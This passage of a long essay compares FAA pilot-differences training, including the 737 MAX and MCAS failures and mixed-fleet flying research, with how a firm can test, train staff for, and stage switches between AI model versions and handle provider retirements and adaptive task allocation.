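Pilots also have to stay current, which means having enough experience or practice within a set period. A pilot who has completed the special training for the MAX doesn't have to repeat it to stay current on both the NG and the MAX, because Level B training is enough. But pilots of both generations have to practise dealing with unreliable airspeed readings at least every 36 months, in either generation's simulator. The FAA lets boards set such intervals because a pilot could otherwise pass repeated checks without ever practising a rare but important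 procedure.

The FAA recommends that pilots who fly more than one generation of the 737 alternate between them in their regular proficiency checks, which captains take every six months and other crew members every year. A captain who flies two generations therefore has a full check on each once a year, and a first officer once every two years. An airline may replace some of the remaining checks on differences between generations with a questionnaire or an oral review, as long as pilots don't gradually lose knowledge or skill as a result. A check on the differences alone doesn't reset the due date of a pilot's regular check.

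### What changed in 2025

The biggest change is in who takes the tests. Under the old circular, boards generally used the FAA's own inspectors, according to ACT ARC. Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that, after lessons from the reapproval of the 737 MAX, a US law on aircraft certification required the agency to include airline pilots with varying levels of experience. For airliners with 30 or more passenger seats, the people tested now include pilots from US and foreign airlines likely to fly the aircraft, though these pilots don't sit on the board.

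For the evaluation of the 737-10 in May and June 2026, the FAA used two of its own pilots and six others with US, Canadian or Irish licences. The FAA's pilots had 15,500 and 35,000 hours of experience (assuming the figures are flight hours), while the three first officers had between 2,600 and 4,427. A difference between aircraft that hardly troubles a pilot with 35,000 hours may confuse one with 2,600, so the mixed group is a better guide to what will happen at an airline than the FAA's pilots alone.

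Eight pilots is still a small group. If one pilot in ten would have serious trouble with a new aircraft, there is a 43% chance that none of the eight would. The FAA sets no minimum number of test pilots and agrees on the number with the manufacturer for each project.

The new circular also covers human factors more fully. Manufacturers may have to analyse how each change affects pilots and how all the changes affect them together, since ten differences that are easy separately can be demanding in combination. They should also explain what they assume about pilots' reactions. In a safety assessment, a manufacturer can sometimes rate a failure as hazardous rather than catastrophic because it expects the crew to intervene. For large airliners, the FAA now asks for the reasoning behind such expectations, including how long pilots have to respond before the effects get worse. This applies to serious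 failures that nobody has yet studied in service.

This is close to what Leveson recommends for safety assumptions in general. Once the manufacturer writes down how many seconds it expects a crew to need, the board can design training around that figure and see whether ordinary pilots meet it.

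## Where aviation's method failed and how far it fits AI

The FAA tests pilots on a changed aircraft partly to find negative transfer, which happens when a habit learned on one machine causes an error on another. For example, a typist may hit the wrong key on a new keyboard because the delete key is in a different place. *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety‐Critical Professions* (Pennings, Landman and Groen, 2025) reports that the risk is greatest when two tasks look alike but work differently. People are less likely to apply an old habit to a task that looks unfamiliar.

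Aviation Week's *The Challenges Of Staying Qualified In Two Aircraft* describes six business jets that the same pilots flew. Five showed the glideslope, the correct path down to the runway, on the left of a display instead of the usual right. On four of those five, the right side showed whether the aircraft was too fast or too slow, so a pilot who looked there out of habit could mistake the speed pointer for the glideslope. In November 2004 one of the jets crashed in fog on its approach to Houston, killing all three people aboard. The display layout is only one possible cause.

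There are many stories like this but few good experiments. Pennings and colleagues found only about a dozen recent studies of negative transfer, most of them in laboratories, so they interviewed ten training experts, eight of them from aviation. All ten agreed that organisations don't usually measure the effects of this training, partly because much of it is compulsory.

Training can also teach the wrong habit. In 2001 an American Airlines pilot reacted to turbulence from another aircraft by pushing the rudder hard one way and then the other until part of the tail broke off. US investigators thought an unrealistic simulator exercise might have taught him to react so strongly.

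### Studies of pilots who fly two aircraft

Lyall (1990), in *The effects of mixed-fleet flying of the Boeing 737-200 and -300*, studied two versions of the same aircraft. Lyall and New (2005), in *Analysis Methods for Determining the Safety Consequences of Mixed-Fleet Flying*, studied the Boeing 767-400 and 777, which are separate types. They listed how switching between the two might cause errors. They relied on procedures and training to address the minor errors, and examined the potentially critical ones in a study that followed pilots over time, partly with video.

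Lyall and Wickens published a study in the same year, probably of the same two aircraft. PRISM's *Risks Associated With Pilots Flying Dissimilar Aircraft* (2014) reprints parts of it. Airlines with an approved mixed-fleet programme typically let a pilot go three months without flying one of the aircraft. But Lyall and Wickens tested pilots who flew only one aircraft for six months and then had to fly the other without refresher training. They concentrated on unusual situations, such as engine failures and missed approaches, where their analysis had predicted the most trouble.

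Performance got worse on only a small proportion of the study's measures, though on more of them after the longer gap. The small number is reassuring because the study counted even differences that fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance. This also means that some of the differences may be due to chance. Both aircraft came from one manufacturer and shared many procedures, so the result is weak evidence about less similar pairs.

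Lyall and Wickens's main remedy was to make the procedures the same on both aircraft. The steps after an engine failure on takeoff differed, which made the missed approach different too. They believed removing this difference would eliminate most of the variation they saw in the manoeuvres. They also recommended using the same crosswind limit and the same minimum altitude for the autopilot.

IFALPA's *Mixed Fleet Flying* (2015), a position paper from the international pilots' federation, opposes the practice because differences in handling, layout and procedures make it hard for pilots to stay highly competent. Boeing, however, argued that nobody had shown that pilots moving between types had caused a serious accident, according to Learmount and Phelan's *Is cross-crew qualification delivering its promises?* Such a link is hard to prove. A Wall Street Journal article reprinted by PRISM says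 that the captain in a 2009 crash near Buffalo pulled back on the controls just before a stall, a response he had learned on another model for very different circumstances. But a startled pilot might do the same without that training.

Mixed-fleet flying can also weaken a pilot's sense of what is normal. In March 2009, the first officer of an Emirates Airbus A340 at Melbourne entered a takeoff weight of 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9. The captain checked the figures but missed the error. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit several antennae before it climbed away. *Tailstrike and runway overrun*, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, examines why the resulting speeds hadn't looked wrong to the crew. According to findings published by the Aviation Safety Network, the pilots regularly saw such different weights and speeds that they found it hard to know what was reasonable.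 Mixed-fleet flying probably made the typing error harder to notice, though it didn't cause it.

Some researchers doubt that training can be planned aircraft by aircraft. Soo, Mavin and Roth observed pilots who flew one aircraft type with two flight deck layouts in *Mixed-fleet flying in commercial aviation* (2016). They concluded that a crew and its equipment form a different working system in each layout, even though the authorities treat the aircraft as the same type.

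### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines save money when a new aircraft needs little new training. *The Common/Same Type Rating* (1989) warned that pursuing these savings was risky, because large cockpit differences could increase pilots' workload and the wish to keep aircraft alike could delay new technology, including safety technology.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 and wanted pilots of the previous 737 generation to fly it without simulator training. A US House committee later found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required a simulator. Boeing therefore already needed a Level B result, meaning a lesson without a simulator, years before the FAA's board ran its tests.

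The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added MCAS, a function that automatically moved the stabilizer to push the nose down, so that the aircraft would feel like earlier 737s. Boeing at first intended MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, but in early 2016 it extended the function to low speeds and let it move the stabilizer about four times as far. A false reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor could now set it off repeatedly.

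In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA whether the company could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, saying pilots would hardly ever encounter it. The FAA agreed, but the staff who decided on training didn't know how much more powerful the function had become. Their 2017 report required Level B training and did not mention MCAS. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

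The board's flight tests were unlikely to reveal the omission. When MCAS worked properly, it made the MAX feel more like the older aircraft, so pilots comparing the two had little difference to notice. To find out what would happen if a sensor failed, somebody had to know about MCAS and simulate the failure.

On October 29, 2018, a false sensor reading caused MCAS to push down the nose of Lion Air Flight 610 repeatedly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training.

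Boeing and the FAA then told pilots in writing to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. In effect this was Level A training, a page that might take a minute to read, but the procedure could be very hard to carry out with alarms sounding and the ground approaching. On March 10, 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 faced the same failure. They cut the power to the motor that moves the stabilizer, as the procedure required, but couldn't move it by hand at the speed they were flying. Flight data suggest that they switched the power back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

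Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS activation within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. The tested pilots therefore faced an easier problem than the crews of the two aircraft that crashed.

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and act only once each time the angle of attack gets too high. Pilots now need simulator practice for only a few of the differences, so the original table was wrong about a few rows, though these were the most important.

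Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers of airliners must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, including how that system can fail. The law also brought airline pilots into the board's evaluations. The FAA did not revise its circular in response until 2025, when it also added a form for feedback on its reports. The disclosure rule makes hiding a system riskier, but the board still depends on manufacturers to understand what they have built.

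### What a firm can copy

A firm that uses AI can adopt the named baseline directly by comparing the new model with a pinned version of the old one, including the prompt and harness. Aviation's concern about small changes adding up also applies. Suppose four releases in a year each introduce one new kind of error, and the firm sends a notice each time. A handler who returns from a year's leave faces all four at once, but the latest notice describes only one.

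The firm can avoid this by keeping its earlier comparisons. ACT ARC's *Revisions to the Flight Standardization Board Report Template* (2019) includes a draft FAA template that adds a paragraph for each evaluation of revised software and keeps the previous paragraphs. With a file like that, the insurer can show the returning handler how the current model compares with the one she last used.

An office could also adapt the tests on untrained pilots. The insurer could ask five of its ten handlers to check closed claims processed by the new model, without telling them what has changed. Each handler's set contains ten deadline errors. If the handlers find about 35 of the 50, the same share they caught with the old model, their existing habits are good enough and a notice is enough. If they find 15, they need practice. Because these five have now seen the answers, the insurer can then train the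 other five and test them on the same claims. In the same way, the FAA tests whether old habits work separately from whether the training does. Five handlers are too few for a precise answer, but enough to reveal a large drop in the share of errors caught.

Lyall and Wickens's remedy may save more effort than any training. If a new model puts the relevant clause at the end of its answer instead of the beginning, the insurer can change the prompt to put it first again, and nobody has to learn a new layout. However, the MAX shows the danger of making a new machine feel like the old one. If the prompt makes the new model's decisions look exactly like the old model's, the handlers lose a visible sign that its errors have moved to deadlines. The insurer should keep the layout the same and tell the handlers that the new model makes errors on deadlines.

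Aviation is also careful about pilots who fly several types of aircraft. The FAA lets them hold only as many type ratings as they can keep current through practice, Learmount and Phelan explain. A handler who uses one model for claims and another for letters may, like the crew at Melbourne, lose her sense of what a normal answer looks like. A pilot knows which aircraft she is flying, but some AI products pass certain questions to an older model, and a user who misses the notice won't know which model answered. The firm's software should show the model's name next to each answer wherever the provider supplies it.

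### Where the comparison breaks down

Boeing's engineers could have listed MCAS because they had designed it. An AI developer can list changes to a model's price, context window or tools, but can't tell from the weights which insurance claims the model will get wrong. Somebody has to test the model on claims to find out, and a sample can miss errors. A new error that affects one claim in 200 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random test of 200 claims. An empty row in an AI difference table therefore means only that nobody has found a difference yet.

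A model's answers also vary from run to run, whereas a switch on an aircraft normally does the same thing each time. If a trainer tries to demonstrate live an error that the model makes 40% of the time, most attempts won't show it, and handlers might conclude that the provider has fixed the problem. It is better to train them with saved answers.

Another difference is that airlines may fly a new version of the 737 for decades, while the next AI model may follow in a few months. A firm can't test every release as thoroughly as the FAA tests an aircraft, but it can pin its model version, skip some releases, and run the full procedure only for upgrades in which its first tests find a new kind of error.

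The biggest gap is that there is no equivalent of the FAA's board between an AI developer and the firms that rent its model. An airline gets a published training minimum, backed by rules it can't legally ignore. An insurer renting a model has to work out its own minimum, repeating much of the same work as thousands of other firms, and can't force the developer to disclose a change. A shared testing body could help by checking developers' claims and publishing results for common tasks, but it wouldn't know how a particular insurer's handlers read deadlines.

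The firm has to be both the manufacturer that wants approval and the board that grants it. A manager who has promised savings from an upgrade has an incentive to limit training, much as Boeing did, because training costs money and delays the switch. Someone other than that manager should decide how much training people need, and the firm should set the pass mark before it sees the results.

In some ways the firm has an easier job than the FAA. It can run the same 200 claims through both models overnight, which costs far less than test flights. Most office errors are also easier to correct than a pilot's, so a lighter procedure is reasonable for work that somebody can fix later.

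### A difference table for one upgrade

The following table is an illustration, and its figures are invented. The insurer is moving from `assistant-2026-11-09` to an imaginary `assistant-2027-02-15`. It has adapted the FAA's levels to office work:

- **A:** read a notice, with no check
- **B:** take a short lesson and answer a few questions
- **C:** practise one kind of check on closed claims, then look for planted errors
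- **D:** practise whole claims at normal speed, with planted errors throughout
- **E:** retrain for what is effectively a new job

In each pair of letters, the first is the training and the second is the check afterwards.

| Difference | Evidence from 200 claims | To the new model | Back to the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on deadlines | All ten of the new model's errors | C/C | A/A |
| Errors on endorsements | 11 with the old model, none with the new | A/A | B/C |
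| Policies with several endorsements | No errors in 20 claims, so the rate could still be almost 14% | A/A: keep checking as before | A/A |
| Questions about mould sometimes go to an older model | Four claims, and a release note about biology filters | B/B | A/A |
| The model lists all 19 exclusions instead of the two or three that matter | Nearly every claim | None, once somebody has fixed the prompt | None, if the old prompt comes back too |
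| Highest levels | | C/C | B/C |

The highest levels set the requirement, as in the FAA's summary tables, so every handler practises finding deadline errors before the switch, even though the other rows require at most a short lesson and a few questions. Nothing reaches Level D because the steps of the job stay the same.

The table's row on several endorsements records a gap in the evidence, much like the FAA's "Not Evaluated". If the insurer left the row out, a handler might take the better overall result on endorsements as a reason to stop reading them closely.

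The last column is useful if the new model causes trouble and the insurer has to return to the old one quickly. By then the handlers may have spent three months concentrating on deadlines. A short lesson should be enough to remind them how to check endorsements, but the insurer still plants a few errors to find out whether they have started checking again.

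## Switching over before the old model is withdrawn

Once the imaginary insurer has tested the new model and trained its handlers, it has to choose a day to switch. A pinned version lets it wait, but only until the provider withdraws that version. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, for example. The dated name and the alias both stopped working that day, and programs that still request the model get an error.

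According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retires old models to have enough computing capacity for new ones. A firm that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't face retirement deadlines, but it gives up closed models, which are usually stronger.

### How much notice providers give

The minimum notice depends on the provider and the kind of model, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google explain in their documentation.

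| Provider | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and image models, as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-5: announced June 11, 2026, for December 11 |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: announced November 23, 2026, for January 22, 2027 |
| Google | Two weeks for previews, none stated for stable models | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: announced February 26, 2026, for March 9 |

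These minimums aren't completely reliable. Google's example falls three days short of the two-week minimum. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons, and in October 2026 it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 without giving a reason in its list of retirements.

Anthropic also publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each active model, normally a year after release. For Fable 5.2 that is November 9, 2027, so a firm can plan much further ahead than 60 days. But Amazon and Google set their own dates for the Claude models they host, and Anthropic advises customers on any cloud platform to look up the date instead of relying on an email.

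After a provider withdraws a model, requests for it may go to another model instead of returning an error. On October 8, 2026, Google announced that it was now sending requests for `gemini-3.7-flash`, a stable model it had released eight weeks earlier, to `gemini-3.8-flash`. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* records a similar change on December 1, when Google began sending requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` to `gemini-3.8-flash`, which doesn't accept all the same settings. In September, Google had said it would keep serving the 2.5 models until further notice.

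Companies that resell access to models can do the same. In *does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?*, James asked the software company Vercel which model he was paying for, because his benchmark results looked wrong. Vercel replied that it had rerouted requests to the successor, since many customers relied on the old model and would otherwise have had downtime.

Rerouting is convenient for a hobby project, but an error would be safer for the insurer. An error stops work, so everyone knows about it. After a silent reroute, handlers would go on checking for the old model's mistakes.

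People who use a finished product may get less time to switch than those who use the API. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later but leave it in the API. OpenAI had already removed the model from ChatGPT once and brought it back, partly because some paying users said they needed more time to move their work.

### What developers did when models shut down

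In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied how developers respond to retirements by searching GitHub, where developers publish code. The search found 22,555 commits (saved code changes, each with a short message) from 2024 to 2026 that mentioned a retired model together with words such as "deprecated" or "migrate". Kim matched 5,139 of them to retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 of those concerned models that had already shut down.

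Two graduate researchers independently read a sample of 300 matches and agreed that only 62% were real moves away from a retired model. The false matches included updates to a list of models and moves to the retired model from an even older one. False matches were more common before shutdown than after, so Kim reweighted the results. This raised the share of moves made after the shutdown date from 72% to 82% (95% confidence interval: 79% to 84%).

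The abstract goes too far in assuming that any application moved after the shutdown date had already started failing. The two readers classed only 40% of the real late moves as repairs. Another 45% looked like planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% tidied up lists of models. So perhaps a third of all moves were clear repairs, though some developers may have fixed a fault without describing it.

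Of the late changes, only 9% came within a week of the shutdown and 55% within three months. Popular projects were as late as obscure ones. Among 85 projects that went through more than one retirement, 73% of moves were late the first time and 73% were late in subsequent retirements, although the later fixes came sooner after the shutdown. Some programs sent their requests through a layer that makes models easier to swap, but 70% of their changes were late too.

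Kim found that developers were less likely to switch late when they had more notice. The table gives the unadjusted shares for some of the retirements.

| Retired model or service | Notice in days | Changes made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
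| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Kim estimates that doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late change by roughly 60%. If 90 of 100 projects were late with two months' notice, about 78 would be late with four.

That estimate depends heavily on the Assistants API, an OpenAI service for building assistants. Among the other retirements Kim lists, about 86% of changes were late when the notice was 60 to 76 days, and about 78% when it was six to eight months. Developers may have planned earlier for the Assistants API because leaving it meant rewriting code instead of changing a model's name. Kim also collected the data only about a month after the service closed, when most late changes had probably not happened yet. If they arrive as slowly as they did elsewhere, the final figure will be closer to 40% than 14%. A year's notice probably helps a lot, but we can't tell from these data how much.

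### What breaks and what it takes to fix

Among the real late moves, the readers found a mention of something broken in 63% of moves away from Anthropic's models, 29% of moves away from Google's and 19% of moves away from OpenAI's. Usually the program got an error and the feature stopped working.

In 14 of 180 real moves, however, the program hid the failure. Some developers had written code that replaced an error with an apology, an empty result or a demonstration answer. One program for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. The insurer could easily have this problem, because its software already treats an empty field as missing information. If the software also leaves every field empty when the model is unavailable, handlers might conclude that customers had filled in their forms badly.

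Changing the model name doesn't always restore service, since the replacement may reject settings the old model accepted. In the October 2026 version of its API, for example, Anthropic removed the setting that controls randomness, and requests that include it return an error. Developers rarely blamed pinning itself, citing a pinned, dated name in six of the 118 real moves on which the two readers agreed.

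The amount of work depended on the type of application.

| Type of application | Share of changes | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Agents and tools | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Search in stored documents | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 |

The figure for agents may be too low. Among the moves the two readers confirmed as real, the medians for the last three types were between 224 and 411 lines.

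Fine-tuned models, which a firm has trained further on its own examples, need the most work because the extra training doesn't carry over to the replacement. OpenAI withdraws them together with the model they are based on. It will stop accepting new self-service fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027, so customers may not be able to repeat the training there.

Few developers checked what else had changed. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mention an evaluation or a regression suite (tests to check that what worked before still works), and 11% of the code changes add a line of testing or evaluation code. A developer who only replaces the model's name will find out whether the program runs, but not whether the new model makes different mistakes.

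The commit records Kim studied cover only public code, whereas a company with paying customers may assign someone to watch for retirement dates. Developers may run tests without mentioning them, or stop using a model months before they delete its name from the code. Projects that nobody fixed don't appear in the records. Commits also don't show whether people had to take over the model's work, or whether the finished work got worse.

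### Tursio's two forced migrations

*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes the process from inside Tursio, a company that sells software for turning questions in ordinary language into database queries. Tursio built the product on GPT-4-32k in 2023. In June 2024 OpenAI announced that it would shut that model down a year later, so Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. In April 2025 OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4.5-preview as well, and Tursio moved again, to GPT-4.1. OpenAI now advises against using preview models for critical work unless the customer can switch models at short notice.

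Tursio's old prompts passed every regression test on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Each customer question triggers an average of 33 model calls, so if 2% of calls failed independently, nearly half of all questions would involve at least one failure. Tripathi and colleagues don't report how many questions actually went wrong.

Tursio had relied on GPT-4 to infer what people meant. When someone asked how a figure had changed "over time", GPT-4.1 left out the instruction to sort the results by date. Both newer models misread the column TIMES_LATE as a measure of time. GPT-4.5-preview also added remarks such as "could not find" to its output, which Tursio's software couldn't read. These were mostly changes in behaviour, and Tursio fixed them by writing much more explicit prompts, some of which grew from a few lines to a page. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed all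 the tests.

Tursio then built a set of 110 questions for future migrations, based on hundreds of real workloads. The easy ones name the operations they need. The moderate ones rephrase easy questions or repeat earlier failures, and the hard ones leave operations implicit. For each new model, the team follows these steps:

1. Run the 110 questions and find the failures.
2. Rewrite the prompts that failed, with the provider's prompting guide as a reference.
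3. Repeat until every question passes.
4. Run the older regression tests. If any fail, add similar questions to the set and start again.

The first migration took a couple of months, and Tripathi and colleagues say this procedure reduces the time to a couple of weeks, a big difference for anyone with 60 days' notice. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the team kept changing the prompts until the tests passed. The account also doesn't cover how Tursio moved its customers over after the tests, or what it would have done if the new model had failed in use.

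### Switching in stages

OpenAI recommends sending representative requests to the old and new models and comparing their outputs, speed and cost before moving live work. Gradual switching is common in software, but neither Kim nor Tripathi and colleagues tested whether it prevents harm. The plan below is an example for the insurer, which has ten handlers, 250 claims a day and 60 days' notice.

| Days | What happens | Condition for moving on |
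|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | Test on the 200 closed claims; fix prompts | No unexplained new kind of error |
| 15–28 | Both models process live claims, but handlers see only the old model's answers | A supervisor has read the claims on which the models disagree |
| 29–35 | Two trained handlers use the new model | Fewer than 20 errors in the first 250 claims |
| 36–49 | The other handlers train and switch in two groups | Error rate and time per claim stay within agreed limits |
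| 50–60 | Everyone uses the new model, with the old one in reserve | None; the old model shuts down |

The last ten days matter because the insurer can't switch back after the old model shuts down. If it switched to the new model on day 59, it would have almost no time to discover a problem and go back.

If the firm runs both models on the same claims for two weeks, each processes about 2,500. If they differ as often as they did in the test, the supervisor has about 250 disagreements to read. No customer is at risk, and the main cost is paying for a second model. The supervisor will miss errors that both models make, and the comparison can't show how handlers respond to the new model's answers, because handlers don't see them. If the new model can send letters or make payments, the firm has to block those actions during the comparison.

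The insurer can move a small share of claims to the new model by giving it to two handlers. Assigning claims to the models at random would give a fairer comparison, but every handler would then have to switch between two patterns of error all day, as pilots of mixed fleets switch between aircraft. Good results from the two handlers may partly reflect their skill, so the insurer can compare them with the handlers' own earlier work. It should finish each claim with the model that started it.

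The new model was wrong on 5% of the test claims, so the insurer expects 12 or 13 errors in the trial's 250 claims. A second person counts the errors by checking each claim against the policy. If there are 20 or more, the insurer goes back to the old model. If the true error rate is still 5%, this would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. If the rate has doubled to 10%, it would happen nearly 90% of the time. Some errors should stop the trial immediately, such as a letter that promises payment before approval.

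To return to the old model, the insurer needs the old prompts, settings and harness as well as the model itself, and its handlers have to resume their old checks. It also needs a record of which model worked on each claim, so that someone can review the affected ones. There would be 250 claims to review after the two-handler trial, compared with 1,250 if everyone had switched for a week.

**Working without either model.** Suppose a handler who completes 25 claims a day with the model can complete ten without it. Ten handlers would finish 100 of the day's 250 claims, and 750 would be waiting after five working days. The insurer has to decide in advance which customers come first, probably those who can't live in their homes. It also has to give handlers current forms and direct access to policies. If handlers assess a few claims a week without the model to keep up their skills, they will notice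 when a form is out of date or a policy can't be opened.

A second provider's model could take over some of this work. In Kim's data, 16% of the moves that named a destination added another provider alongside the first. The backup needs its own tests before an emergency, because it will make different errors from the main model.

### What model developers could do

Developers could give more notice. Kim argues that they would lose few customers by doing so, since only 8% of the moves with a stated destination were to another provider. But keeping an old model available also takes computing capacity, which is Anthropic's stated reason for retiring models. Announcing a fixed retirement date at launch would help firms plan even if the model's lifetime stayed the same. Microsoft does this on its cloud, where it sets the retirement date 18 months after launch and promises a period in which customers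 can use both the old model and its replacement.

Warnings should also reach the people who maintain the software. Kim points out that an email to whoever opened the account may go to a contractor who has left, and suggests including a warning in the API's responses. OpenAI already provides shutdown dates in a form that software can read, so a firm could have a program check them daily.

Change logs are most useful when they describe changes in behaviour. According to Releasebot, Google warned in its notice about replacing Gemini 4 Argon with Gemini 4 Carbon that Carbon may think for longer on complex tasks, which can increase delays and costs. Google also listed the settings to review. An insurer would also like to know which kinds of document the new model reads less well than the old one, but a developer can report that only for tasks it has tested.

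Developers can also train a new model to keep more of the old one's correct answers, for example with the penalty that Bansal and colleagues proposed. Yan and colleagues' method for image recognition pulls the new model towards the old one's answers, especially where the old one was right. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to language models by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for a particular task. Their method reduced negative flips by up to 40% in updates such as Llama 1 to Llama 2.

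Pressure to agree with the old model can stop a new one from learning a better general rule, although in principle the new model could keep every correct answer and fix only the errors. Suppose the insurer could choose between its new model, which gets 190 of the 200 claims right, and a more compatible version, which gets 189 right. The compatible version has only two negative flips, both on deadlines, but it still makes nine of the old model's errors, seven of them on endorsements.

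If handlers catch every error of the kind they look for and no others, they miss four of the compatible version's errors. With the more accurate model, they miss all ten until they learn to check deadlines, and then they miss none. If learning takes one month, the more accurate model causes less harm overall only if the insurer uses it for more than two and a half months. Compatibility therefore matters more when models change often or when people are slow to discover their mistakes.

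The developer of a general-purpose model would have difficulty deciding which old answers to preserve, because it has millions of users and doesn't know which answers each firm relies on. A firm with its own open model and a set of checked claims does know, so it could train an adapter like the one in *MUSCLE* for its own task.

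## Letting the division of work change during operation

So far the imaginary insurer has changed how it divides work only at planned moments, such as when it switches to a new model. Between those moments, every claim takes the same route, whether the handlers are idle or a storm has just tripled the queue. The insurer could instead let tasks pass between people and the AI during operation.

In adaptive allocation the system decides when a task passes between person and machine, and in adaptable allocation the person decides. The National Academies credit this distinction to Oppermann (1994) and to Miller and colleagues (2005). The Academies' example of an adaptive system takes over the controls of a US fighter aircraft when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Coding agents use both kinds of allocation. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains how a Claude Code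 user can press Shift+Tab to change which actions need her approval, which is adaptable. In auto mode, one of these modes, a second model reviews Claude's actions in the user's place, so the system decides which actions go ahead.

Adaptive allocation began as a response to a problem with automation. People who only watched a machine for failures soon became worse at spotting them, according to *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, so designers occasionally gave them small manual tasks. William Rouse's version, adaptive aiding, monitored a person's performance and estimated how much more work she could handle. In the 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues argued that adaptive allocation might be the best way to match a job's demands to a person's capacity.

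Miller and Parasuraman (2007) later developed an adaptable method based on delegation. The operator picks a "play", a template for reaching a goal, and can set some of the details or leave them to the machine. The insurer could write a play for storms in which the model settles small claims alone while handlers deal with families who can't live in their homes. In experiments with unmanned vehicles, plays have reduced workload even in situations the plays were not designed for.

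### What triggers a change

Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) separate what an adaptive system changes from what triggers the change. The table combines the triggers that the National Academies list with invented examples about the insurer.

| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Handlers assess claims without the model every Friday morning |
| An event | A storm warning starts the storm play |
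| Measured performance | A handler who misses two planted errors gets fewer claims to check |
| Workload or physical state | The queue passes 100 claims (researchers also use heart rate and pupil size) |
| A prediction | A model of the handler's work forecasts an overload at three o'clock |
| The person's request | A handler hands over her letters for the afternoon |

### What the experiments found

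*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020) reviewed the research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It found that adaptive automation generally improved people's performance and their understanding of the automation. Limited evidence suggested that it also helped them notice failures and recover. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of studies since 2000, found reliably lower workload and moderate gains in performance.

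Changes in the level of automation may not need to depend on a person's performance. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, compared two groups of people supervising several unmanned aircraft. In one group the level of automation followed each person's performance, and in the other it changed with elapsed time. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, so the benefits reported earlier may have come from any change that renewed people's attention. But the levels changed more often in the performance group, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Ruff and colleagues recommended a follow-up with paired participants, which could give both groups the same number of changes.

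It also matters whether a change shifts work to the system or to the person. *Adaptive automation* describes a driving experiment in which one system took over the steering when the driver was distracted, while another steered until the driver was distracted and then forced her to take over. Drivers reported the lowest workload with the system that took over when they were distracted. Its steering was also 100% reliable, so they didn't have to watch it.

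Calhoun (2022), in *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, reviewed studies that directly compared adaptable and adaptive systems. According to the National Academies' summary of her review, adaptable systems generally did better on workload, performance and people's preferences, though there were few studies. But more choice doesn't always help. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), people who could choose how much information an automated adviser gave about its advice used that advice no more accurately than people with a fixed setting.

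A system can also propose a change and wait for consent. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 US Army aviators doing several simulated tasks at once. A program estimated each aviator's workload and either offered to automate a task or automated it without asking. The display either showed the automation's state and reasons or hid them.

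Aviators understood the situation much better when they had a choice (an effect size of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1). Trust was also better (0.34). Contrary to what Vogl and colleagues expected, showing the reasons increased workload (0.35). The best combination was a choice with a plain display, and the worst was a forced change with a detailed one. This was a computer task with few participants, so the exact figures may not carry over to a cockpit, let alone an office. Still, asking first has little downside when a few seconds' delay does no harm.

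### Who chooses, and who is in charge

Controlling the division of work is an extra task for the person doing the work, and she most needs to do it when she is busiest. The National Academies cite research in which operators became too busy to change the level of automation. For example, a handler facing 40 urgent claims may never open the menu that would let her pass 30 of them to the model. Adaptive systems make that decision for her, but they can add supervision during busy periods and save little effort in quiet ones.

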